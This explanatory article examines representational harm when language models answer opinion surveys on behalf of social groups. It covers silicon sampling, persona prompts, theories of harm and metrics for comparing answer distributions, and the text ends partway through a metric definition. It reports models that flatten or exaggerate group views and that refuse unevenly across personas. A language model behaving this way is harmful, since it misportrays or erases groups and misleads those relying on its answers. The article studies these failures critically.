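# Representational Harm When Language Models Speak for Some Groups and Not Others

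## What does it mean for a language model to answer for a group?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting how a passage is likely to continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. People use them for facts and help with work, but also ask them about matters of opinion, such as whether a practice is wrong, what voters want, or how older customers would take to a new product. Some researchers and companies have a model fill in whole questionnaires in place of human respondents. These answers stand in for somebody's views, and they match the views of some countries and social groups better than others. A model may give no answer at all for some groups. Scholars discuss these failures as representational harm, which comes from how a system portrays or leaves out a social group, as distinct from the harm of withholding a loan or a job.

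A model's answer to a survey question is a set of probabilities, and people need to know this before they can say that the model represents Russians or Republicans badly.

### How a question yields an answer distribution

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gives the example that "home" is likely to follow "Can you come" and "bananas" is not, while after "Can you eat", "bananas" is the likelier word. To write a longer reply, the program picks one of the likelier continuations, adds it to the text and computes new probabilities for the next step. The choice is partly random, so the same question can produce different replies on different runs.

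Developers train these models in two stages. The first adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next word well across an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet. The second, preference tuning, pushes the model towards answers that human raters prefer, or that a reward model (a second program that imitates such raters) scores highly. A base model has been through only the first stage, while the chatbots most people use have been through both. Either stage can affect whose opinions a model's replies resemble.

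Multiple-choice surveys work well with next-token prediction. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) took 1,498 questions from the Pew Research Center's polls of Americans, gave a model each question with lettered options, and recorded the probability it assigned to each letter as the next token. They ignored all other tokens and rescaled the letters' probabilities to add up to one. The result is an answer distribution, the share of probability on each option. Its human counterpart is the share of respondents who picked each option, weighted by the pollster to correct for an unbalanced sample.

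Suppose a question has options A to D, plus an option E for "Refused", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.05. The remaining 0.15 goes to words that aren't options. A to D add up to 0.80, so dividing each by 0.80 gives an answer distribution of 50% A, 25% B, and 12.5% each for C and D. Santurkar and colleagues left E out of that sum and calculated refusal separately, as E's share of the total for all five options, which here is 0.05 out of 0.85, or about 6%.

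Researchers can also ask a model the same question many times and count the replies. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) did this with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, collecting 30 sets of answers for each of 2,012 participants in a survey in Singapore.

A poll result of 30% is the share of respondents who chose an option, and those people disagree with others in their country. When a model puts 30% of its probability on the same option, the figure instead describes how likely one program is to continue one piece of text that way. Santurkar and colleagues write of the "opinions" of language models for brevity, but they treat these as reflections of the people who shaped the model, including the writers of its training text, the raters and the designers.

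### The default answer, the persona prompt and the refusal

A model can speak for a group in different ways, and a single survey question is enough to distinguish them. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) put 2,556 questions from two cross-national surveys to a preference-tuned model from the AI company Anthropic. One question was whether the respondent personally believes that sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue, or that it depends on the situation.

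They first asked the question as it stood, without naming a group. A model's answer to such a prompt is its **default answer**, and here the model put 67.3% of the probability on "depends on the situation" and 0.8% on "morally unacceptable". Among real respondents, about 31% of Americans and about 31% of Russians chose "morally unacceptable". A reader who took the default answer to represent public opinion would wrongly conclude that hardly anyone disapproves. Some mismatch is unavoidable because populations differ. Santurkar and colleagues point out that no single distribution can match both Democrats and Republicans on issues where they are far apart, such as guns.

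Durmus and colleagues then asked how someone from Russia would respond. Disapproval rose from 0.8% to 73.9%, more than twice the true Russian figure, and "morally acceptable" fell to 0.5%, although 42.1% of Russians had chosen it. The model cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity in its explanation. Naming the country replaced an answer that left out disapproving Russians and Americans with one that explicitly attributed far too much disapproval to Russians.

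Strictly, that prompt asks for a report about Russians, whereas a **persona prompt** tells the model to answer as a person with stated attributes, such as age, race or country. Santurkar and colleagues tried three ways of supplying these attributes. For a Democrat, the prompt could include an earlier survey question answered "Democrat", a short self-description that mentions the party, or an instruction to pretend to be a Democrat. For each question, they kept whichever version brought the model's answers closest to the group's, which is a generous test. A model used in place of a person in a survey, answering under a persona prompt, is called a synthetic respondent, and a set of them is called a silicon sample.

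The model may also give a **refusal**, a reply in which it will not answer or will not take on the persona. The question about unmarried sex nearly produced one. In the written version of the default answer, the model picked "depends on the situation" and then added that, "as an AI system", it does not make moral judgments or hold personal beliefs on such issues. When the prompt named Russia, the model dropped this disclaimer and gave a firm verdict on the Russians' behalf. If a model answered the question for a Christian persona but refused for a Muslim one, there would be an answer distribution, good or bad, for Christians and none for Muslims.

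Models do refuse unevenly in this way, though the clearest measurements come from tasks other than opinion polls. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) gave 16 freely downloadable models 15 personas that varied by gender, race, religion and disability, and set them tasks such as rating how offensive a text was. With the persona "black", some models never refused and others refused 40% of the time. Refusals had become rare in newer versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, but more common in newer versions of Google's Gemma.

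The wording of a refusal matters too. Some of the replies that Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues collected said that an AI has no personal opinions, while others called the request inappropriate or asked for more context. A model that disclaims opinions for every persona treats all groups alike, and one can defend that as caution, but the defence doesn't apply if the model answers for some personas and not others. Santurkar and colleagues go further and say that any response to a subjective question, "including refusal", encodes an opinion.

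### Where synthetic respondents came from

The idea of surveying a model in place of people owes most to Argyle and colleagues, political scientists and computer scientists at Brigham Young University. They worked with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Most critics treated a model's bias as a single property of the whole system, but Argyle and colleagues argued that GPT-3 contained many biases, each tied to a kind of person, because its training text came from many kinds of people. With the right opening text, a researcher could get the model to reproduce one group's biases without the others'.

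They named the property that would make this work "algorithmic fidelity": the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social contexts inside a model mirror those found within a range of human subpopulations. It is a demanding notion. Getting a national average right is not enough, since the model also has to reproduce which views go together and who holds them. Argyle and colleagues set four criteria:

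- Readers cannot tell the model's responses from human ones.
- Readers can infer the respondent's background from the response.
- The response follows naturally from the background in form, tone and content.
- The responses show the same links between ideas, demographics and behaviour as human data.

They set no numerical pass mark, and asked instead for repeated support across data sources, measures and groups.

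One obstacle was obvious from the start. The people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of any electorate, so a model left to itself will overproduce some kinds of speaker. Write $V$ for a vote and $B$ for a backstory, meaning a short description of a person. The share of votes in a population is then

$$P(V) = \sum_B P(V \mid B)\,P(B)$$

where $P(B)$ is how common each kind of person is and $P(V \mid B)$ is how that kind of person votes. Silicon sampling discards the model's own $P(B)$ and takes the backstories from a representative survey of real people. The model supplies only $P(V \mid B)$. This repairs the mix of respondents. It does nothing for the answers themselves, and Argyle and colleagues say plainly that the method holds only as long as the model gets $P(V \mid B)$ right.

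For their main test they used the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of US voters. For each respondent they wrote a first-person backstory from up to ten facts, including race, gender, age, ideology, party and churchgoing, in sentences such as "Politically, I am a strong Republican." Then they had GPT-3 complete a sentence that began "In 2016, I voted for", and counted the respondent as a Republican voter if the Republican candidate's name got more than half the probability. The first two columns of figures below show the average Republican share, and the other two show how often GPT-3 agreed with the respondent.

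| Election | GPT-3 | Survey | Agreement, everyone | Agreement, independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | 85% | 59% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | 87% | 62% |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | 89% | 53% |

These results are striking for a program not built to forecast votes, and the last row covers an election held after GPT-3's training text ended in 2019. But the backstory already stated the person's party, and most American partisans vote for their own side. Agreement was 97% among strong partisans in all three years, but not far above chance among independents, for whom the party label is no help. Argyle and colleagues fairly note that political scientists also find independents hard to predict, but it remains unclear how much the model captured about anyone beyond their party.

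Two further studies tested other parts of the definition. In one, GPT-3 answered in place of people from an earlier survey and, as they had, listed four words to describe Democrats and four to describe Republicans. Human judges thought that people had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. The judges correctly guessed the supposed writer's party for 52.8% of GPT-3's lists and 60.1% of the human lists, with 33% expected by chance, so a list could pass for human and still reveal less about its writer's politics. In the other study, GPT-3 used a respondent's answers to eleven questions to predict the twelfth. The associations between answers were close in strength to those in the human data.

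Argyle and colleagues limited their claims to groups and to US politics. They did not expect each silicon subject to match the person it was modeled on. They mainly had in mind testing question wordings and hypotheses before paying for human respondents. The low price made this attractive, as the word-list study cost $29 in GPT-3 fees. They used GPT-3 as a base model, before preference tuning became standard, so their results may not hold for the chatbots that later researchers have used as respondents.

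The practice has since grown well beyond one laboratory, and a search by Lam and colleagues covering January 2023 to mid-2026 turned up 75 preprints that make substantive use of it. Companies have followed: Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tastes without distinction*, report that the survey firms Qualtrics and Verasight are trying out "synthetic panels", and the polling company Gallup has begun research of its own, according to Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*

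## What counts as a representational harm?

The Anthropic model that Durmus and colleagues tested put Russian disapproval of unmarried sex at 73.9%, when only about 31% of Russians had expressed it. This error did not deprive any Russian of a loan or a job, so calling it a harm requires a concept of harm that doesn't depend on lost resources. Scholars still disagree about what that concept covers.

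### Allocation and representation

The term "representational harm" comes from a 2017 conference paper, *The Problem With Bias*, by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach. Much of the early research on fairness in machine learning dealt with what they called allocative harms, in which a system unfairly deprives members of a social group of an opportunity or resource, typically in hiring, lending or housing. But image search and translation programs seldom distribute opportunities or resources. Katzman, Wang and colleagues explain in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) that the outputs of such systems instead affect what people believe about social groups, and so those groups' standing in society.

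Crawford presented the distinction to a larger audience the same year, in a keynote at a leading machine-learning conference. As Gizmodo (2017) reported, she said that a system does representational harm if it strengthens "the subordination of some groups along the lines of identity", whether or not it withholds resources. One of her examples came from the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney, who found in 2013 that searching Google for a "black-sounding" name brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. An employer who sees such an advertisement may reject the applicant, which is an allocative harm. Crawford argued that linking Blackness with crime also does harm outside hiring, because it shapes how people see Black people.

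Crawford's slides, as summarised by Packt Hub, also said that allocative harm is easier to measure, because it happens at the moment of a decision and one can count who got the loan, while representational harm affects attitudes slowly and is hard to formalise. In Crawford's view, representational harm is also at the root of allocative harm. She listed five types: stereotyping; failures of recognition, as when camera software took Asian faces to be blinking; denigration; under-representation, as when an image search for chief executives returned a single woman at the bottom of the page; and ex-nomination. *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024) credits a five-part scheme of this kind to the 2017 paper. Ex-nomination, a term from the critic Roland Barthes, means that a dominant group goes unnamed, so its outlook passes for everyone's. A model's default answer can have the same effect, since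 it isn't attributed to any group.

### What an output does to a group

Katzman and colleagues studied image tagging, in which software attaches descriptive words to photographs. They argue that such a system does representational harm when it helps to reproduce a harmful social hierarchy, casting some groups as inferior and confining them to subordinate positions. The harm is to the standing of the group, and so to all its members, whether or not they appear in the photograph. They name four ways of doing it:

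- Reifying a group means treating its boundaries as natural and fixed. Software that sorts every face into "man" or "woman" does this.
- Stereotyping applies an overgeneralised belief, as when a system tags female doctors as nurses.
- Demeaning suggests that a group deserves less respect. Google Photos tagged Black people as gorillas. A system that tags a religious group's wedding clothes "costume" is also demeaning, if less blatantly.
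- Erasing denies a group recognition, as when a system fails to tag people in hijabs as people, or reduces a suffragist march to "people", "walking" and "street".

Several of Katzman and colleagues' observations about tagging photographs also apply to survey answers. An accurate output can still do harm. Some systems tend to tag men with professions and women with their looks, and even if every tag is correct, the pattern suggests that work matters for men and appearance for women. Fixing one harm can also cause another. Forcing a system to use similar tags for Black and white football players would remove a stereotype, but it could also deny that race affects the players' lives, which is a form of erasure. Katzman and colleagues sorted the existing measures of unfairness in tagging into five families, one of which compares distributions, and showed that each family could detect any of the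 four types of harm. So a gap between two distributions doesn't show which type of harm, if any, a researcher has found.

*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the literature for using "harm" to mean variously what a system does, the impact of what it does, and the wider consequences of building such systems. However, *Identifying Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023), a review of 172 works, found strong agreement on how to define representational harm. Both can be right, since researchers can share a one-sentence definition and still measure different things under it.

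To separate the meanings, Corvi and colleagues borrow from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who treated utterances as acts. The words "Can you pass the salt?" make a request, and if the request works, somebody passes the salt. Stereotyping, demeaning and erasing are acts like the request, which a language model performs in producing a text, and representational harm is their effect in the world, like the passing of the salt. Corvi and colleagues don't think that a program intends anything, so they take the purpose of an output to be what a human reader infers from it by following the ordinary conventions of language. They then define each act by the similarities and differences claimed in it.

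| Act | What the utterance does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | Presents a group's members as alike and as different from others, and treats the shared trait as a mark of authentic membership | "Gay men are not very masculine" |
| Demeaning | Disempowers a group by setting it apart, without treating the trait as a mark of authentic membership | Calling bisexual people "messed up" |
| Erasing | Disempowers a group by making a hierarchy look simpler, or the groups in it more alike, than they are | Denying that bisexuality is real |

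Flattering generalisations can also count as stereotypes. Merely mentioning a group meets none of the definitions. A statement that gay people may face discrimination at work brings a hierarchy to mind, but the statement would entrench that hierarchy only if it also presented the hierarchy as right, gave a reason for it, encouraged people to act on it or was meant to rearrange it.

### Is the misrepresentation itself the harm?

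Corvi and colleagues call harm an effect, by which they mean the entrenchment of a hierarchy. They hold that this happens when the model produces the text, though readers' beliefs and feelings may change then or later. A trained annotator could therefore find the harm by reading the text, without asking anyone whether it had changed their mind.

Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, had already argued for defining representational harm by its effects on what people think and feel. They surveyed existing definitions and called most of them behaviourist, because those definitions focus on observable conduct, such as derogatory language or discrimination, and not on mental states. Suppose a bank's software rates an applicant as a credit risk but still judges a loan appropriate. The applicant gets the money, so there is no allocative harm, but they may come away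 with a lower opinion of themselves.

Behaviourist definitions, they argue, rest on the assumption that people come to believe the negative associations they see, which overlooks readers' own critical judgement and experience. The definitions also leave it unclear whether an output causes inequality or only reflects it, and they count as harmful some associations that may be permissible. For example, showing less educated people as less creditworthy could be a fair description of the economy and useful to anyone designing better policy. Deleting that association might lead banks to lend to people without the support they need.

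Chien and Danks therefore locate representational harm in changes to thought, feeling and emotion that could hurt someone, and treat conduct as a symptom. They list questionnaires that psychologists already use for related conditions, including stress, social anxiety and regret over decisions. Their definition also seems to cover changes in people outside the group. If a model's answer leads a pollster to believe that three in four Russians condemn unmarried sex, that change in belief might hurt Russians, even if no Russian saw the answer. The definition is hard to apply, though. Surveying users after every exchange would bias the results, so Chien and Danks expect that researchers will often have to infer mental changes from shifts in behaviour, and the same behaviour can fit many states of mind.

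The two accounts differ on whether an answer that nobody believes can be harmful. Suppose a model gives a demeaning answer in the voice of a Muslim respondent, and its only reader laughs it off. Chien and Danks would find no harm unless the answer affected that reader in some other way. Corvi and colleagues would say that it still entrenched a hierarchy. Their account is harder to apply to an answer that nobody reads, because they also hold that an output's meaning depends on a person interpreting it. A silicon sample can contain thousands of such answers, of which the researcher sees only the totals.

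There is a good practical argument for judging harm by outputs. Beliefs about groups change slowly and under many influences, so nobody could trace a prejudice to one chatbot reply. Chien and Danks themselves note that an effect too small to matter for one person's decision to apply for a job can matter across a whole group. Proof of effects may take a long time, and the outputs accumulate in the meantime. But judging by outputs makes the claim of harm true by definition, because if producing the text already counts as entrenchment, no finding about readers could count against the claim.

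Part of the disagreement is about terminology. In *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024) draw on the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who defined a harm as a setback to an interest, which leaves someone worse off than they would otherwise have been, and a wrong as unjust treatment. Either can happen without the other. Radiation for cancer, for example, harms the body without necessarily wronging the patient. A demeaning answer that no one believes could wrong Muslims without harming them, and one could object to it without evidence about its effects. Diberardino and colleagues add that talking only about harm may understate what companies owe people, because a claim of wrongdoing often implies stronger obligations.

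Feinberg's definition also raises the question of which alternative to compare a synthetic survey with when judging whether it harms a group by leaving it worse off. A bad synthetic survey of Russians may serve them worse than a proper poll but better than the hunch of a researcher with no data.

Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, think the debate has put too much weight on accuracy. They take their standard from the political theorist Nancy Fraser, for whom justice requires "parity of participation", meaning that all adult members of society can deal with one another as peers. For that, people need enough material resources and freedom from institutionalised norms that depreciate some kinds of people. On this standard, a portrayal is unjust if it helps to lower a group's status in this way, even if it is accurate. Image searches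 for "doctor" once returned mostly men, which roughly matched the American profession but arguably still reinforced women's lower status.

They have two further doubts about accuracy. Someone has to decide what an accurate portrayal of a group is, and the group's members disagree about that. Groups also have no fixed boundaries or character, so training a model to match one portrayal may entrench the version that the group's more powerful members prefer. These doubts apply more strongly to depictions of rituals or ways of life than to poll results. The share of respondents in Russia who chose a given survey answer is a definite number, even if Russians disagree about what it is to be Russian. But that number still depends on which question someone chose to ask and how they defined the group.

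Engelmann and Susser's standard, parity of participation, is hard to use. Fraser holds that no metric can calculate it, and Engelmann and Susser accept that people must settle it by public argument. A researcher with a table of mismatches therefore has grounds to suspect an injustice but can't establish one from the table alone. None of the rival accounts treats inaccuracy by itself as sufficient for harm.

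### What a claim of erasure needs

Erasure is the type of harm that a numerical shortfall most readily suggests. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, set out six things that anyone claiming it has to specify (NLP is natural language processing, the field that builds software to handle human language):

- the target, meaning who or what goes missing;
- the object of analysis, meaning where one looks for the erasure, such as a system's output;
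- the background conditions, meaning social or historical patterns that the output ought not to reproduce;
- the base knowledge, meaning the information that the output ought to reflect;
- an alternative, meaning a different output that reproduces those patterns less;
- the de-emphasis, meaning how the actual output plays the target down compared with the alternative.

They define erasure as a de-emphasis of the target that meets all these conditions. Their example is a news summary saying that a man "died in an officer-involved shooting" rather than that police officers shot and killed him. Both summaries could be based on the same article, but the first obscures who did the shooting. Critics have documented the same habit in news reporting about the police.

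Most of the list is easy to fill in for the Russian answer. The target is the 42.1% of Russian respondents who called sex between unmarried adults morally acceptable. The object of analysis is the model's answer distribution for Russia, the base knowledge is the survey, and the de-emphasis is the drop from 42.1% to 0.5%. But the survey doesn't establish the background conditions, which require evidence of a damaging pattern, such as outsiders habitually portraying Russians as uniformly traditional. A distribution closer to the survey would be more accurate, but without that evidence, nobody has shown that it would be better in the sense Liu and colleagues intend.

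Liu and colleagues make a similar criticism of earlier work on "geographic erasure". That work compared the probability that a model completes "I am from" with a given country against that country's share of the world's English speakers. Liu and colleagues ask why the probabilities should match those shares rather than, for instance, each country's share of the model's users.

### Five errors in an answer distribution

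An answer distribution can be wrong in ways other than leaving people out. The invented figures below are for a question with three options (oppose, unsure, support) and two groups of equal size. Each cell gives the percentages for the options in that order. Net support is support minus opposition, and the last column gives the difference between the groups.

| Answers | Group A | Group B | Gap in net support |
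|---|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | 30 / 40 / 30 | 50 / 30 / 20 | 30 points |
| Wrong average | 20 / 40 / 40 | 40 / 30 / 30 | 30 points |
| Flattening | 5 / 90 / 5 | 30 / 70 / 0 | 30 points |
| Compression | 35 / 40 / 25 | 45 / 30 / 25 | 10 points |
| Exaggeration | 25 / 40 / 35 | 55 / 30 / 15 | 50 points |
| Silence | no answer | 50 / 30 / 20 | none to compute |

Each error can occur without the others, though the Russian answer combined a wrong average with flattening. Corvi and colleagues wrote their definitions for single utterances and say the definitions would need some adaptation to cover distributions, so matching these errors to types of harm relies partly on analogy.

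A wrong average is not always a representational harm. If a model overstates a religious minority's support for longer library hours by twenty points, it misinforms a librarian who relies on it. If it overstates the minority's support for political violence by as much, it can stereotype or demean the group, because the error repeats an accusation the group already faces. When the answers resemble what outsiders say about a group more than what its members say, the error is misportrayal, which Angelina Wang and colleagues have tested for experimentally. Answers can also drift towards those of a dominant group, which fits what Engelmann and Susser call erasure, because the model has replaced the group's distinctive views. The direction of an error therefore matters as well as its size, and judging the direction requires knowing how others already see the group.

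**Flattening** portrays a group's members as all alike, which is part of what Corvi and colleagues mean by a stereotype. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a form of essentialising, or treating a group as if one nature defined everyone in it, and as particularly harmful to groups with a history of one-dimensional portrayal. Because of that history, a model that flattens every group equally still adds to an old caricature of some groups, even though it puts none below another. Flattening can also do harm within a group, and Fraser applies her standard to relations among a group's own members too. A flattened answer may leave out dissenters, such as women who reject their religious community's teaching about women.

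**Compression** resembles erasing, since it makes the groups in a hierarchy look more alike than they are, but only when the lost difference matters socially. A model that showed Black and white Americans giving nearly the same answers about their treatment by the police could hide an experience that depends on race, while one that showed fans of rival football clubs agreeing about ticket prices would hide very little. **Exaggeration** supplies a stereotype's claim that a group differs from everyone else. Together with flattening, it comes close to a full stereotype, missing only the idea of authentic membership. A persona prompt arguably adds that idea, because it asks for an answer *as* a Muslim or *as* a Russian, and a reader may take the reply for what a real member of the group would say.

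A model's refusal to speak for a group can erase that group, but only if the model could have done something better. Engelmann and Susser treat a group's absence as a way of disempowering it. But if the model would otherwise have produced a caricature, refusing may harm the group less. Katzman and colleagues describe a similar dilemma in image tagging, where removing the tags for a social group can make its members less exposed to surveillance and violence but can also withdraw recognition from them. The case for harm is strongest when a model refuses for only some groups and somebody uses the results, for instance when a company discards the refusals and presents the remaining synthetic respondents as a picture of its customers.

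In all these cases, a history of subordination helps to explain why an error would lower a group's standing. Relying on the answer can do a separate harm, even where there is no such history. If a town council cuts a bus route because its synthetic residents didn't seem to mind, the real residents lose a service, whoever they are. That harm is allocative, and it would be just as bad if the wrong figures had come from a careless poll of real people.

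### Do majority groups count?

Chien and Danks write that language models threaten "minority and majority groups alike". Their definition covers every group, since using a chatbot can lower anyone's self-esteem. The definitions from Katzman and colleagues and from Corvi and colleagues require a harmful hierarchy, which seems to rule out harm to the groups at the top.

A group's size doesn't determine its status, however. Black South Africans were a large majority under apartheid but had the lowest legal status. Russians are a majority in Russia, but to most users of an American company's chatbot they are foreigners. People also belong to several hierarchies at once. The list that Corvi and colleagues give includes age, disability, religion and socioeconomic status, so a poor or disabled member of a country's racial majority can suffer representational harm even on the narrower definition.

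A dominant group has a harder case to make when it complains of its treatment as a dominant group. Engelmann and Susser adopt Fraser's rule that claimants must show that prevailing norms keep them from participating as peers, and that the remedy would not keep others from doing so. White supremacists who say that living alongside other races injures their self-esteem fail that test. An error about a dominant group can still mislead everyone who relies on the answer, and the people it harms may be outside that group. Liu and colleagues mention accounts of colonial history that leave out the colonising states, which does not harm those states but shifts responsibility onto Indigenous communities. A model that understated a dominant group's prejudice could likewise make it harder for the targets of that prejudice to be heard.

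## How is a model's spread of answers compared with a population's?

The Anthropic model's error about Russians and unmarried sex was large enough to see from one question. Most errors are smaller, and a claim such as "this model represents older Americans badly" covers hundreds of questions. To support such a claim, researchers reduce many pairs of answer distributions to a single score. Each step requires a choice, and some choices can reverse the conclusion.

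### From a questionnaire to a score

Most studies follow the same four steps:

1. Take multiple-choice questions that a pollster has already put to real people, and work out each group's answer distribution.
2. Put the same questions to the model and obtain its answer distribution.
3. For each question, calculate the distance between the two distributions.
4. Average over the questions.

The choice of questions matters because groups agree about many things. Santurkar and colleagues tested persona prompts on 500 highly contentious questions. For *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) combined 20 datasets of human answers and tested demographic groups on the questions where the groups varied most. They note that the difficulties models have with groups on such questions are probably close to the worst case.

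Researchers can read option probabilities, count repeated replies, or ask the model to state the percentages outright. Reading the probabilities takes little computing time. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) reports that having a model write freely before it answers takes orders of magnitude more, especially with reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing first.

But the probabilities can badly understate how well a model can reproduce a distribution. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) told a model how often a biased coin comes up heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The probability on "H" should have equalled the figure in the prompt, but it was far off. The model came much closer when it wrote out 30 flips in a row or stated the percentages. The same happened with opinions. The table gives GPT-4's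 average distance from the groups it was imitating, measured as the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the distributions to match.

| Method | Average distance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, option probabilities | 0.550 |
| GPT-4, 30 answers in a row | 0.278 |
| GPT-4, stated percentages | 0.229 |
| Equal shares for every option | 0.363 |

GPT-4 did either much worse than random answering or clearly better, depending only on the method. Newer models show a similar pattern. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that most general-purpose models came closer to human distributions when they stated the percentages than when they answered repeatedly. Models trained specifically on human behaviour tended to do the reverse. For example, Centaur-70B ranked second when it answered repeatedly and last when it stated percentages.

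A model that states a poll's percentages accurately may still make a poor silicon sample, because its individual answers may not add up to those percentages. When Meister and colleagues had models write 30 answers instead of stating percentages, the distance from the real groups was 9% larger for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 44% larger for Anthropic's Opus. A researcher who plans to use synthetic respondents should therefore test their individual answers.

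The way a model chooses its words also affects how closely its answers match a population's. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) had a small Mistral model explain its reasons and then answer questions from the World Values Survey, which covers dozens of countries. When the model chose its words partly at random, as chatbots normally do, the average squared difference from Americans' mean answers was 0.022. When it always chose the likeliest next word, the difference was 0.188. Between the real countries he compared, the difference ranged from 0.009 for the United States and Britain to 0.069 for Germany and Iran. Depending on the setting, the same model therefore looked about as close to Americans as another Western country, or much further from them than Germans are from Iranians.

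### What the distance measures

Santurkar and colleagues called their collection of Pew questions OpinionQA, and their score compares two distributions $D_1$ and $D_2$ over a set of questions $Q$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{WD(D_1(q), D_2(q))}{N-1}\right)$$

$N$ is the number of options, leaving out "Refused". $WD$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. The work for each move is the share of answers moved multiplied by the number of places they move along the scale. The largest possible distance is $N-1$, when all the answers must move from one end of the scale to the other, so the score runs from 0 to 1. If the last option is a hedge such as "Neither", it goes in the middle of the scale.

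Suppose a question offers four options from "A great deal" to "Not at all", and everybody answers "A great deal". A model that puts all its probability on the next option, "A fair amount", scores 1 − 1/3, or 0.667. A model that puts it all on "Not at all" scores 0. Santurkar and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance because many other measures treat the options as unrelated and rate both models as equally wrong.

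Durmus and colleagues used 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which does treat the options as unrelated. It compares each distribution with the average of the two, $M$:

$$JS(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k \log_2\frac{p_k}{m_k} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k q_k \log_2\frac{q_k}{m_k}}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

With logarithms to base 2, the distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no option in common. The measure suits questions whose options have no order, such as which party someone would vote for. But in the example above, the model that chose "A fair amount" and the one that chose "Not at all" would both score 0.

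Either score can make a poor model look good. Suppose that on a question with four ordered options, group G's answers are (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1) and group H's are (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1). A model always picks option 2, whichever group the prompt names. Turning its answers into G's means moving 0.1 by one option, 0.4 by one option and 0.1 by two, a total of 0.7. The model's score with G is 1 − 0.7/3, or 0.767, and its score with H is the same. Turning G's answers into H's means moving 0.3 by two options, a total of 0.6, so the two groups score 0.8 with each other. The table adds two other simple ways of answering.

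| Answers | OpinionQA score with G | OpinionQA score with H | Jensen-Shannon score with G | Jensen-Shannon score with H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other group's | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.627 | 0.627 |
| Always option 2 | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.371 | 0.371 |
| 25% on each option | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.730 | 0.730 |
| The average of G and H | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.809 | 0.809 |

On the OpinionQA score, a model with no variety and no group differences is rated nearly as close to each group as the groups are to each other. The Jensen-Shannon score is much lower for that model, but it can still miss a lack of group differences. The model in the last row scores well on both measures, although it also gives both groups identical answers.

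A Jensen-Shannon score also doesn't show what kind of error lowered it. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports that models most often fail by using a narrower band of the scale than people do. The score reflects this narrowing only indirectly, so the study also divides the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of the human answers. A ratio below 1 means the model's answers are less spread out. Comparing only averages can miss even more. In *Beyond Averages* (2026), models' mean answers about how much people would buy looked close to the human means, but no model matched the human distributions as well as a baseline that gave the same distribution under every condition of the experiment.

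Different measures can also give conflicting results for the same answers. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared models with human security experts. Agreement was high on a Jensen-Shannon measure but poor on a chi-square score, because the models gave too much probability to options that few experts had chosen. Chi-square divides each squared error by the expected share, so errors on rare options count heavily. When a rare option is the view of a small minority, an error on it may be the most important one.

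Hu and colleagues give their score a baseline by comparing the model with random answering, which would split answers evenly among the options. They divide the model's distance from the human answers by the even split's distance from them, then convert the result so that 0 means no better than an even split and 100 means a perfect match. The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten scored below zero. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and larger ones generally did better, so newer models may well score higher.

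### Are the differences between groups right?

A model that gives every group the population's average answer can score well on all these measures. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) designed a framework that such a model fails. They sort a survey's respondents into cells, each a combination of country, survey wave, sex, age, education, employment and marital status, and prompt the model to answer as a member of each cell. In cell $i$, the survey's answer distribution is $s_i$ and the model's is $m_i$. The distance $d$ is the Wasserstein distance divided by one less than the number of answer options. The framework has three parts.

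**Accuracy** is the average closeness of the model to each cell, which is the OpinionQA score applied cell by cell:

$$S_{acc} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d(s_i, m_i)$$

**Adaptability** compares how far apart the cells are in the model's answers and in the survey:

$$A = \frac{\text{median}_{i<j}\; d(m_i, m_j)}{\text{median}_{i<j}\; d(s_i, s_j)}, \qquad S_{adapt} = \min(A, 1/A)$$

A ratio below 1 means the model compresses the real differences between cells, and a ratio above 1 means it exaggerates them. Halving the differences lowers the score as much as doubling them, and a model that gives every cell the same answers scores 0.

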